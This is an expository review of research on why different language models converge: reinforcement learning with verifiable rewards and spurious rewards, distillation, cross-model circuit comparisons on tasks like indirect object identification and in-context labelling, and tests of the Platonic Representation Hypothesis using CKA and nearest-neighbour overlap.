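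The theory would also be harder to defend if models mastered single skills in ordinary text but still failed at most pairs of skills after being scaled up another tenfold. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that showing models examples of simple tasks sometimes made them worse at the combined task, because they struggled to recognise and assemble the skills. But these were artificial tasks in a prompt, whereas Arora and Goyal's guarantee covers only text like the training text.

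### Rewarding correct answers

Many developers now also share the objective used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. The program rewards correct attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi 1.5 were early models trained this way. Models from many companies have since begun to write long reasoning in which they try alternatives and check their own work.

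The shared reward may have created this way of reasoning, or it may have brought out something pretraining had already taught. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning. Each model got many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

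A made-up test with two problems shows how both results can be true. Before training, the model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and the other in 2%. Afterward, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But over 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, since its chance of solving the harder one at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or over 99%. The trained model would solve only the first.

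Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's results, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution was sound. They found the same pattern on programming problems, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. They conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

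That conclusion may not hold for all training of this kind. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning could surpass the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can surpass the base model when it uses a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems. Whether training has added an ability also depends on how many attempts one allows. If a base model would solve a problem once in a billion attempts and its trained version solves it once in ten, most users would call that a new ability.

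### When random rewards work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more surprising sign that the starting model matters. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the format. But according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse.

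Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the model. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards are meaningless. Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, and strengthening that tendency would raise its score if such reasoning helps it find correct answers.

Leaked test questions are another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers found the clipping effect too small to explain the result and saw gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's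 answers are.

Some of the gain may not have needed training. A follow-up paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that an irrelevant prompt improved the same Qwen model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a base model with worked examples in its prompt, since adding them requires no training.

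*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern. The prompt apparently triggers a behaviour that random updates can then strengthen.

The cause is still disputed, but the same training clearly affects different models differently, so a shared reward is not enough to make models alike. Models that do come to reason alike probably had similar tendencies before that training.

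### Common ancestry

Those similar tendencies may come from shared web text, since developers train their models on many of the same encyclopedia articles, forum answers and worked solutions. Similar tokenizers can also contribute, because models that receive 147 as a single token all have to learn which digits it contains.

Distillation creates a closer relationship between models, because a developer trains a student model on answers from a stronger teacher model. DeepSeek made one student by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that this student solved more problems than the original Qwen model at every number of attempts they allowed. The version trained by reinforcement learning, however, lost its lead over the original as attempts increased. Distillation can therefore pass on abilities that the student lacked. If two companies distil from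 the same teacher, their models may reason alike even though neither company discovered the method.

Shared skills are weaker evidence of common ancestry than shared odd mistakes, because any model might learn to carry the one in sums to improve its predictions. Even a student model distilled from a teacher model learns only from the teacher's text, so it may reproduce the teacher's steps with quite different internal components.

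### Why the causes are hard to separate

Suppose a skill is useful for one prediction in a million in ordinary web text. Two companies notice that a popular benchmark requires it and add practice material, which makes the skill useful for one prediction in 10,000. In one version of the quantization model, the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it comes up. Both models would then learn it in about a hundredth of the time, and the ability would probably appear in smaller models from both companies.

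In that case, the benchmark gave the companies a reason to add the data, the data contained examples of the skill, and the prediction objective made the models learn it. If both companies bought their practice material from the same supplier or generated it with the same model, common ancestry would also contribute to the shared ability. The models might have learned the same algorithm, so evidence of a shared mechanism would not rule out benchmark pressure.

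Researchers cannot separate these causes by comparing finished models, because the companies' objectives, data and benchmarks all overlap. They have to train models themselves and change one thing at a time. Michaelov and colleagues varied the architecture while holding the text and tokenizer fixed, and others have changed the training text to study how models represent numbers. Removing the influence of benchmarks is harder. The web is full of exams and worked solutions, including the sources of MMLU's questions, so even a developer who ignores every benchmark will train on a lot of similar material.

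## Do different models use the same circuit for the same task?

Researchers can compare the internals of two models from different companies as they do the same task, but whether the models count as using the same circuit depends on how much has to match. Models A and B from the addition example could match in their answers, in their algorithm, or also in their components. Components match if the same types do the same jobs in both models, such as one type of attention head finding a word and another copying it. Individual heads can't be usefully matched, because head 6 in layer 9 of one model has no natural counterpart in a model with more layers.

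### A sentence with two names

Much of this research uses a small task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The answer is a single word, the main wrong answer is the other name, and the sentence is easy to vary. In 2022, Kevin Wang and others worked out how GPT-2 small does the task. The model has only 124 million parameters and gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

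*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the heads involved. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", where they attend back to the first one and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S is for subject) use this record to keep the name-mover heads from attending to John. The name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy that name to the output.

Even with a description this detailed, people can disagree about what counts as the same algorithm. Suppose model A avoids the position of the repeated name, while model B avoids the name itself, wherever it appears. Both find the repeated name and output the other one, so they use the same algorithm under a broad description but different algorithms under a more detailed one.

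Activation patching would also distinguish model A from model B. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name comes first instead of second. If a researcher copied the steering signal from this sentence into the original one, model A would avoid the first name and wrongly answer "John", while model B would still answer "Mary".

### One task, several circuits in one model

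Several studies from 2026 suggest that a model often has more than one circuit for the same task, which makes it harder to compare models. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier signals made each head attend where it did, one prompt at a time. On the two-name task, the circuits fell into clusters according to the form of the prompt. The order of the names mattered most in GPT-2 small, while Pythia-160M was sensitive to smaller changes in wording. Heads received different signals in different clusters, so a model seems to have more than one way of finding the right name. When the researchers ran the task in four languages, the same components were at work, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

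In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They checked whether a circuit found on one variant did about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit. The circuits carried over in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs they carried over in one direction only, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other, and in 7 they carried over in neither direction.

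One of the tasks was to recall which object was in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means it matches the full model. The same circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The usual way of finding circuits can hide such differences, because a circuit that merges two mechanisms can still score well on both tasks. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions, the search merged two mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B into a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored below zero on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the combined circuit's connections, 55% appeared only in the box circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit and 28% in both.

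Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see two mechanisms where there is one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how models continue a repeated sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the training text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections.

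The circuits nevertheless did the same thing. Circuits found on rare tokens worked on common ones and vice versa, and the researchers could swap internal values between the two. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same kind of token returned different circuits. A model often has several routes that can do the same job, and a search that removes every unneeded connection leaves only some of them.

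As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where they had confirmed that the rules used separate components, their methods detected this separation. Insensitive tests therefore probably don't explain the copying result, although the tests could have missed differences in accuracy of up to one or two percentage points.

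Results also depend on the size of the components used to build a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. When they built the circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, a typical example shared about 89% of its circuit with the circuit for the task as a whole. But disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as disabling that task's own circuit. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to their task but shared only about 4% of their neurons from one example to the next.

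Li and Subramani also ran two search methods on the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), while circuits that a single method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the task, comparing lists of parts from different companies' models isn't useful, and researchers have to test what the parts do.

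### Testing for a shared algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test called Congruity that compares two models' algorithms without needing a description of either. Many of a model's components play no part in a given task, and changing them produces a new version that does the task in the same way. If models A and B share an algorithm, two versions of A should resemble each other no more than they resemble B.

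The test goes as follows.

1. Find the components of each model that do not affect its answers on the task, and replace their outputs with outputs from a different prompt. This gives altered versions of A and of B.
2. Run the versions on the same sentences and record their internal values.
3. Measure the distance between two versions by how badly a linear formula predicts the values of each from those of the other.
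4. Check whether two versions of A are at least as close to each other as A is to B, then make the same check for two versions of B. Count one point for each yes.
5. Repeat this n times, add up the points to get s, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models work differently, both checks always come out yes, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If the models share an algorithm, each check comes out yes about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1.

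The formula can also mislead because it adds the two counts together. If A's versions are all very similar and B's vary a lot, every check on A could be a yes and every check on B a no. The models would then get a perfect score even though the checks did not behave like coin tosses.

To see whether the test works, Sun and Toneva built models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting. They turned each into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it with different sizes and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour revealed little about which algorithm each one used.

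Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms, so the test can detect partial similarity as well as a full match. The conditions were favourable, though, because training had pushed each variant's internal values to follow the original program. Two models trained separately could follow the same steps but encode them in ways that no linear formula connects, and the test would then wrongly score them as different.

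On the two-name task, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters, using ten altered versions of each and 200 sentences. Average congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92, but between them it was 0.13. At 0.13, a model's own versions are closer to each other than to the other model's versions in about 94% of the checks, compared with 54% at 0.92. The result agrees with earlier studies that traced the circuits directly and found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium, and a different one that the Pythia models shared at every size.

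Much of this pattern could arise because models within each family share their training text, tokenizer and general design, while the two families differ in all three. These differences might make the families' internal values hard to match even if both used the same algorithm. A stronger test would include two unrelated families known to use the same algorithm. A few pairs from different families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, scored higher than the others, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

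### A memory built from the prompt

The most detailed comparison of models from different developers concerns in-context learning. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Each model was given a list of short sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant remarks. After up to twelve examples, the model had to label a new sentence. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to work out what they mean from the prompt.

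In their account, each label in the prompt becomes a memory slot that holds the label and the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint". About twenty writer heads in Qwen's middle layers carry the class from the sentence to the label. When the model reaches the new sentence, it computes that sentence's class, and about ninety reader heads in the upper layers attend to slots with the same class and copy their labels. The reader heads are like induction heads that match on a class of sentence instead of a particular token.

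Keys determine where an attention head attends, and values determine what it copies. The researchers therefore tested a slot's keys and values separately on Qwen's eight most selective readers. They measured the margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the values carried the effect. Patching in only the values from the swapped prompt moved the margin by 2.16 toward the other label, while patching in the keys moved it slightly in the opposite direction. When they instead replaced one example with a sentence of the other class, the keys carried the effect.

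Another group of about two dozen heads, the brakes, pushes against whichever label came last. Disabling them nearly tripled Qwen's margin but left the model biased toward the most recent label. Disabling twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference.

The circuit also has a gate. Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Until some label has appeared twice, Qwen's readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six. Duplicate-token heads, the same kind that detects the second "John", supply part of the signal that opens the gate. When the researchers added this signal to a prompt without repeated labels, the readers'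 attention shifted from the first token toward the slots.

The table compares the three models. For the experiment in the third row, the researchers took the output of twenty readers from a prompt that called for the other label.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels hold the label and the class separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads that work out the new sentence's class | Two heads do 40% of the work | Many heads | Many heads |
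| Share of the change that twenty readers carry | About 60% | All | About half |
| Route from the readers to the answer | Partly through later layers | Partly through later layers | Direct |

Gao and Gao conclude that the three models run the same algorithm with different heads. They counted a step as shared if the same intervention pushed the answer in the same direction in each model, even when the effects differed in size by as much as a factor of three.

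The models differ in more than which heads they use. Llama's gate is much weaker than Qwen's. When no label repeated, Llama still gave one on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. In Llama, the heads that score highest on a standard induction test unexpectedly suppressed the readers, and disabling those heads raised the margin. A researcher who looked only for induction heads might have wrongly concluded that they did the copying.

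### What the architecture forces

The three models agree partly because they are all transformers. A head's attention has to add up to 100%, so a head with nothing to read must still attend to something, often the first token. If a model stores a sentence's class at the label, later heads can find it there only through that label's keys. Gao and Gao expect these features in any transformer that does the task, so finding them in three models is little evidence of whether training leads different developers' models to the same solution.

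The gate is more informative, because a transformer can do the task without one. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial version of the task. In six runs, copying a matching label was always correct, and the models developed slots and readers but no gate. In five other runs, they made the label unpredictable whenever no label had repeated. Four of these five models learned the task, and all four developed a gate.

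The training data therefore determined whether the gate formed. As with induction heads, ordinary text probably has a similar effect on every developer's model, regardless of benchmarks. But developers who add test-like prompts to pretraining may strengthen the rest of the circuit.

Gao and Gao also followed the circuit through training checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models. Both models could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. The ability to hold back when no label repeated came next, appearing between 315 and 839 billion training tokens in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 42 billion in the 7-billion-parameter model. Matching by class came last, appearing by 630 billion tokens in the larger model and never in the smaller one. Any model that learns this algorithm would be expected to follow this order, because each step depends on the ones before it, so the order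 adds little evidence that models converge. But the results do show how a small model can lack an ability because one part of the circuit never forms.

### An ability that grows without a new part

The same study examined an ability that earlier research had reported as emergent. In 2023, Jerry Wei and others found that only large models follow swapped labels, such as examples that label animals "food" and food "animal". Small models tend to go by the words' normal meanings.

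Gao and Gao tested four sizes of Qwen3 and found readers, brakes and a working gate in all four. They then split the margin into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows the meaning of the words. When the labels are swapped, the two parts oppose each other, so the margin is the first minus the second.

| Parameters | Pull of the examples | Pull of the words' meaning | Margin with swapped labels |
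|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Both pulls grow with model size, but the pull of the examples grows faster and overtakes the other. A test that recorded only which label the model ranked higher could show a jump at that point, even without a new mechanism. In OLMo-2 the smaller model lacked a part, while in Qwen3 the balance between existing parts changed, so whether a jump in a score reflects a new circuit has to be checked for each ability.

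The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also have their five strongest readers in the same layers and at the same head numbers. Heads in a layer have no natural order, so nothing about the task makes head 11 more likely than head 12 to become a reader. The match suggests that the two training runs had something in common, such as related starting weights, though Gao and Gao could not determine the cause. Models from the same family can evidently share details unrelated to the task.

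### Three models that rely on different heads

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about shared circuits. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. On the two-name task, all three models almost always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

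For each model, Xu used attention patterns to pick out the kinds of head known from GPT-2 small, then disabled one group at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. An answer counted as correct only if the right name was the most likely of all possible tokens.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
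| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different kind of head mattered most in each model. The largest effects were much bigger than those Xu saw when disabling random heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, for example, disabling random heads caused an average drop of half a point, compared with 18 points for the name-movers. In Pythia, disabling the name-movers slightly improved accuracy, even though they attended to the right name.

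The models look more alike when judged by how strongly they prefer the right name rather than by accuracy. Disabling OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left its accuracy unchanged but cut the difference in log probability between the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore contributed in all three models. When Xu disabled Pythia's name-movers together with its S-inhibition heads, the model slightly preferred the wrong name, so the name-movers mattered too. All three models may well suppress the repeated name and copy the other, but differ in which step they depend on most.

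Xu also tested three other tasks: completing a range of years with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main kind of head with a similar effect. The city task is an exception, because previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and disabling them lowered scores by 32 and 38 points. Xu describes those two models as trained on similar data, which may partly explain the match.

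Xu examined only one training run of each model. In Xu's earlier experiment with a much smaller model, induction heads formed in different places depending on the random seed. The main kind of head might also vary by seed, so some of the differences between developers' models may be due to chance. In Xu's results, GPT-2 small got only 13% of the two-name sentences right, far below the 80% reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the prompts or the scoring.

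### Whether the results conflict

Xu's results are compatible with Gao and Gao's because they concern different levels. Xu asked which kind of head a model depends on most, while Gao and Gao asked whether the same information reaches the same places in the same order, and expected the heads to vary. Gao and Gao also found a difference of the kind Xu describes, since induction heads in Llama did a different job than their name suggests. Both studies are evidence against the idea that a kind of head found in one model will have the same role in another.

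The evidence is more divided on whether models use the same algorithm. Gao and Gao found one algorithm in three model families, while Sun and Toneva's test separated GPT-2 from Pythia on the two-name task. The difference between the tasks may explain these results. To use invented labels, a transformer has to connect each label with the kind of sentence before it, and there may be few ways to do that. The two-name task requires finding the name that appeared only once, which a transformer can do in several ways, including by position and by the name itself.

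How each study searched may also have affected its result. Gao and Gao worked out their account mainly in Qwen and then looked for its parts in the other two models, so they could have missed a second procedure that only Llama uses. Xu looked for kinds of head known from GPT-2, so a model that relied on some other kind would have seemed different. Running the position-or-name patching test on Xu's three models would show more directly whether their algorithms differ.

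Two code models also show partial agreement. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to a programming construct, such as a loop, but not to its keyword elsewhere, such as in a comment. The study ranked 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs by their share of such neurons in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but the signals were clearest in layers 17 to 19 of Qwen and layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek.

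The agreement is probably due in large part to the programming languages. Some keywords are more ambiguous than others, and any model that learns Python has to handle the same ambiguous keywords. Wilam also compared sets of active neurons, not the steps of a calculation, so the two models could use different procedures for the same construct.

### From small tasks to large ones

These tasks are much narrower than the abilities people usually call emergent. Gao and Gao's account covers short sentences, mostly with two possible labels, and does not cover following instructions or long tasks. The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters.

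Even this small task needed a large circuit. Qwen3-4B kept about 60% of its margin when only 79 of its 1,152 attention heads worked normally at the final position. The researchers had to add another 110 heads to account for labels that are ordinary words. Most of the gate's effect on the answer ran through components they had not identified.

A full account of how a model solves a GSM8K problem would have to cover reading the question, choosing the steps and doing the arithmetic, possibly over hundreds of tokens. In December 2026, Anthropic said that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Outsiders also can't run these experiments on the strongest commercial models, because patching and disabling heads requires access to a model's internal values.

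## Do different models represent the world alike?

Tracing circuits is slow, and researchers have managed it only for small tasks. Representations are easier to compare. A researcher gives two models the same inputs, records their internal values and measures how alike the two sets are, without having to know how either model uses those values. The method works on any input, and it can even compare models that process different kinds of data.

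### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their designs, training data and objectives differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are similarly partial records of the same world, so a good enough learner should recover the same structure from either.

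Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models might come to represent the world alike. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks than for one that does only a few. Larger models can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size, which would keep large models from fitting the same data in very different ways.

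They also give a mathematical argument about contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur together from random pairs. In an idealised world, such a learner ends up giving observations a and b the similarity

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If sand and waves occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 10, or about 2.3, whether the learner sees photographs or reads descriptions. The argument requires every observation to capture the event completely, and real ones don't. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. Most language models also learn by predicting the next token instead of by contrasting pairs.

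### Comparing models with different dimensions

One model may represent a caption with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, so researchers can't compare them number by number. Instead, they compare the relations between items. If both models place "beagle" closer to "poodle" than to "tractor", their representations match on that relation.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a global measure because it uses every pair of items. The researcher makes a table for each model, showing how similar the model's representations of items i and j are, and adjusts it so that every row and column averages zero. If the adjusted tables are K and M, then

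CKA = Σ K_ij M_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ M_ij²)

with each sum running over all i and j. The score is 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. The researcher finds the k items closest to a given item in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. For example, k could be 5 and the item could be a captioned picture of a cup of tea.

| | Five nearest neighbours |
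|---|---|
| Image model | coffee, mug, teapot, soup, saucer |
| Language model | coffee, teapot, biscuit, kettle, mug |

The lists share coffee, mug and teapot, so the overlap for this item is 3/5, or 0.6. The final score is the average overlap across all items. Once the lists are made, distances don't affect the score, so coffee could be twice as far from tea in one model as in the other without changing it.

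### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than those that did badly. They then compared image models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it placed close together matched the pictures that the image models placed close together.

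Preparation for language benchmarks is unlikely to explain this agreement, since several of the image models had learned from pictures alone. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, so the two kinds of data may reflect the same human habits as well as the same facts about the world. Huh and colleagues add that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may push models toward similar designs.

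The highest overlap was 0.16, which means that the lists of ten neighbours shared between one and two items on average. Random lists drawn from about 1,000 items would score 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models' benchmark scores with how closely their representations matched those of DINOv2, an image model. HellaSwag scores rose linearly with the match, while GSM8K scores showed something closer to a jump. A gradual change in representations can therefore accompany an abrupt change in a score. The first need not have caused the second, because larger models tend to do better on both measures.

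### When larger models match by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is width, the number of values a model uses for each item. With enough random values per item, each item is much more similar to itself than to any other item, and all pairs of different items are about equally dissimilar. Any two tables of these similarities therefore resemble each other. For pure noise on 1,024 items, CKA, one such score, would be about 0.2 with 256 values per item and about 0.8 with 4,096. Real representations vary in fewer independent ways than noise does, so their chance scores are lower, but the same problem affects them.

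Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances of a lucky match, and deeper models give more.

To find out what chance alone would produce, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that pictures and captions no longer belonged together, and recalculated the best match. They repeated this many times and set a threshold near the top 5% of the results. The calibrated score is

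(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score falls below the threshold. Calibration can reverse a comparison, as these invented scores show.

| | Observed CKA | Threshold | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Larger models | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. However, the models did not agree on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other.

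The evidence for global convergence may be stronger than these figures suggest. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the layers with the highest chance scores may not be the ones that match best, so calibrating the best match can subtract too much. In Meta's first Llama models, calibration turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When the researchers chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in CKA. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

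### What exactly converges

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA uses all pairs and accounts for how similar they are, while nearest-neighbour overlap uses only close pairs and ignores the distances. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They needed a global measure that ignored distances, so they linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects them all with the shortest total length. They counted the links that appeared in both models' trees.

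This overlap also grew with model size and remained after calibration, so You and colleagues concluded that models converge globally as well as locally, but only on which items belong together, not on how far apart they are. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so the new measure mostly repeats a local one. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but they showed no established trend with model size.

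The evidence on distances is more convincing. You et al. weighted each shared link by exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance for mismatch. With τ at 0.01, the local and global scores fell to 5.8% and 5.5% of their original values. At that setting, a link whose lengths differ by 1% counts for only about 37% as much as a perfect match. A test this strict was bound to lower the scores, but it also weakened their rise with model size, which was the evidence for convergence.

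Models could agree on neighbours but not on distances because their training objectives differ. In a simplified setting, Shi and colleagues proved that two contrastive objectives produce distances in the same order but on different scales. A squared distance D under one objective becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) under the other, where t is a training setting. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order is unchanged, so every item keeps its neighbours, but the second squared distance is no longer twice the first.

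The measured overlap also depends on how many items are compared. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), image and language models shared fewer nearest neighbours when researchers kept the number of neighbours fixed and expanded the collection from 1,024 items to millions. A beagle's nearest neighbours might be other dogs in a small collection but beagles in the same pose in a huge one, and a caption may not mention the pose. Overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, or when both models processed the same kind of data. Image and language models seem to share broad categories more than fine detail.

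### What language models agree about

Most of these studies compare language models with image models. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with one another, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. For each model, they ranked all pairs of sentences by the distance between their representations, then correlated the rankings across models. The average correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs but only about 0.10 among the closest pairs. Part of that drop may be statistical, since correlations usually shrink when values cover a narrow range.

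This result and the seemingly opposite one from Gröger and colleagues can both be true. Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree at each scale, while Gröger and colleagues measured whether agreement grows with capability. Two models can also share a sentence's ten nearest neighbours and still disagree about which of the ten is closest.

Wu and Khosla tested what the agreement depends on by giving one model the original sentences and the other altered versions. Replacing "The president advised the doctor" with "The doctor advised the president" barely lowered the correlation. Replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", and similar changes, cut it from 0.43 to 0.18. The models' agreement on who did what to whom therefore depended largely on shared words. Each model may still represent the difference in roles, but that difference has little effect on the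 overall distances, so a similarity score can fail to reflect it even when the answer to a question depends on it.

The correlation was 0.31 even for lists of made-up words. This part of the agreement could come from similar spelling or similar ways of splitting words into tokens. It can't come from a shared model of reality, because the lists describe nothing.

### Which differences count

Two representations can look different merely because one is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that nobody can say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its supporters state which differences of this kind to ignore.

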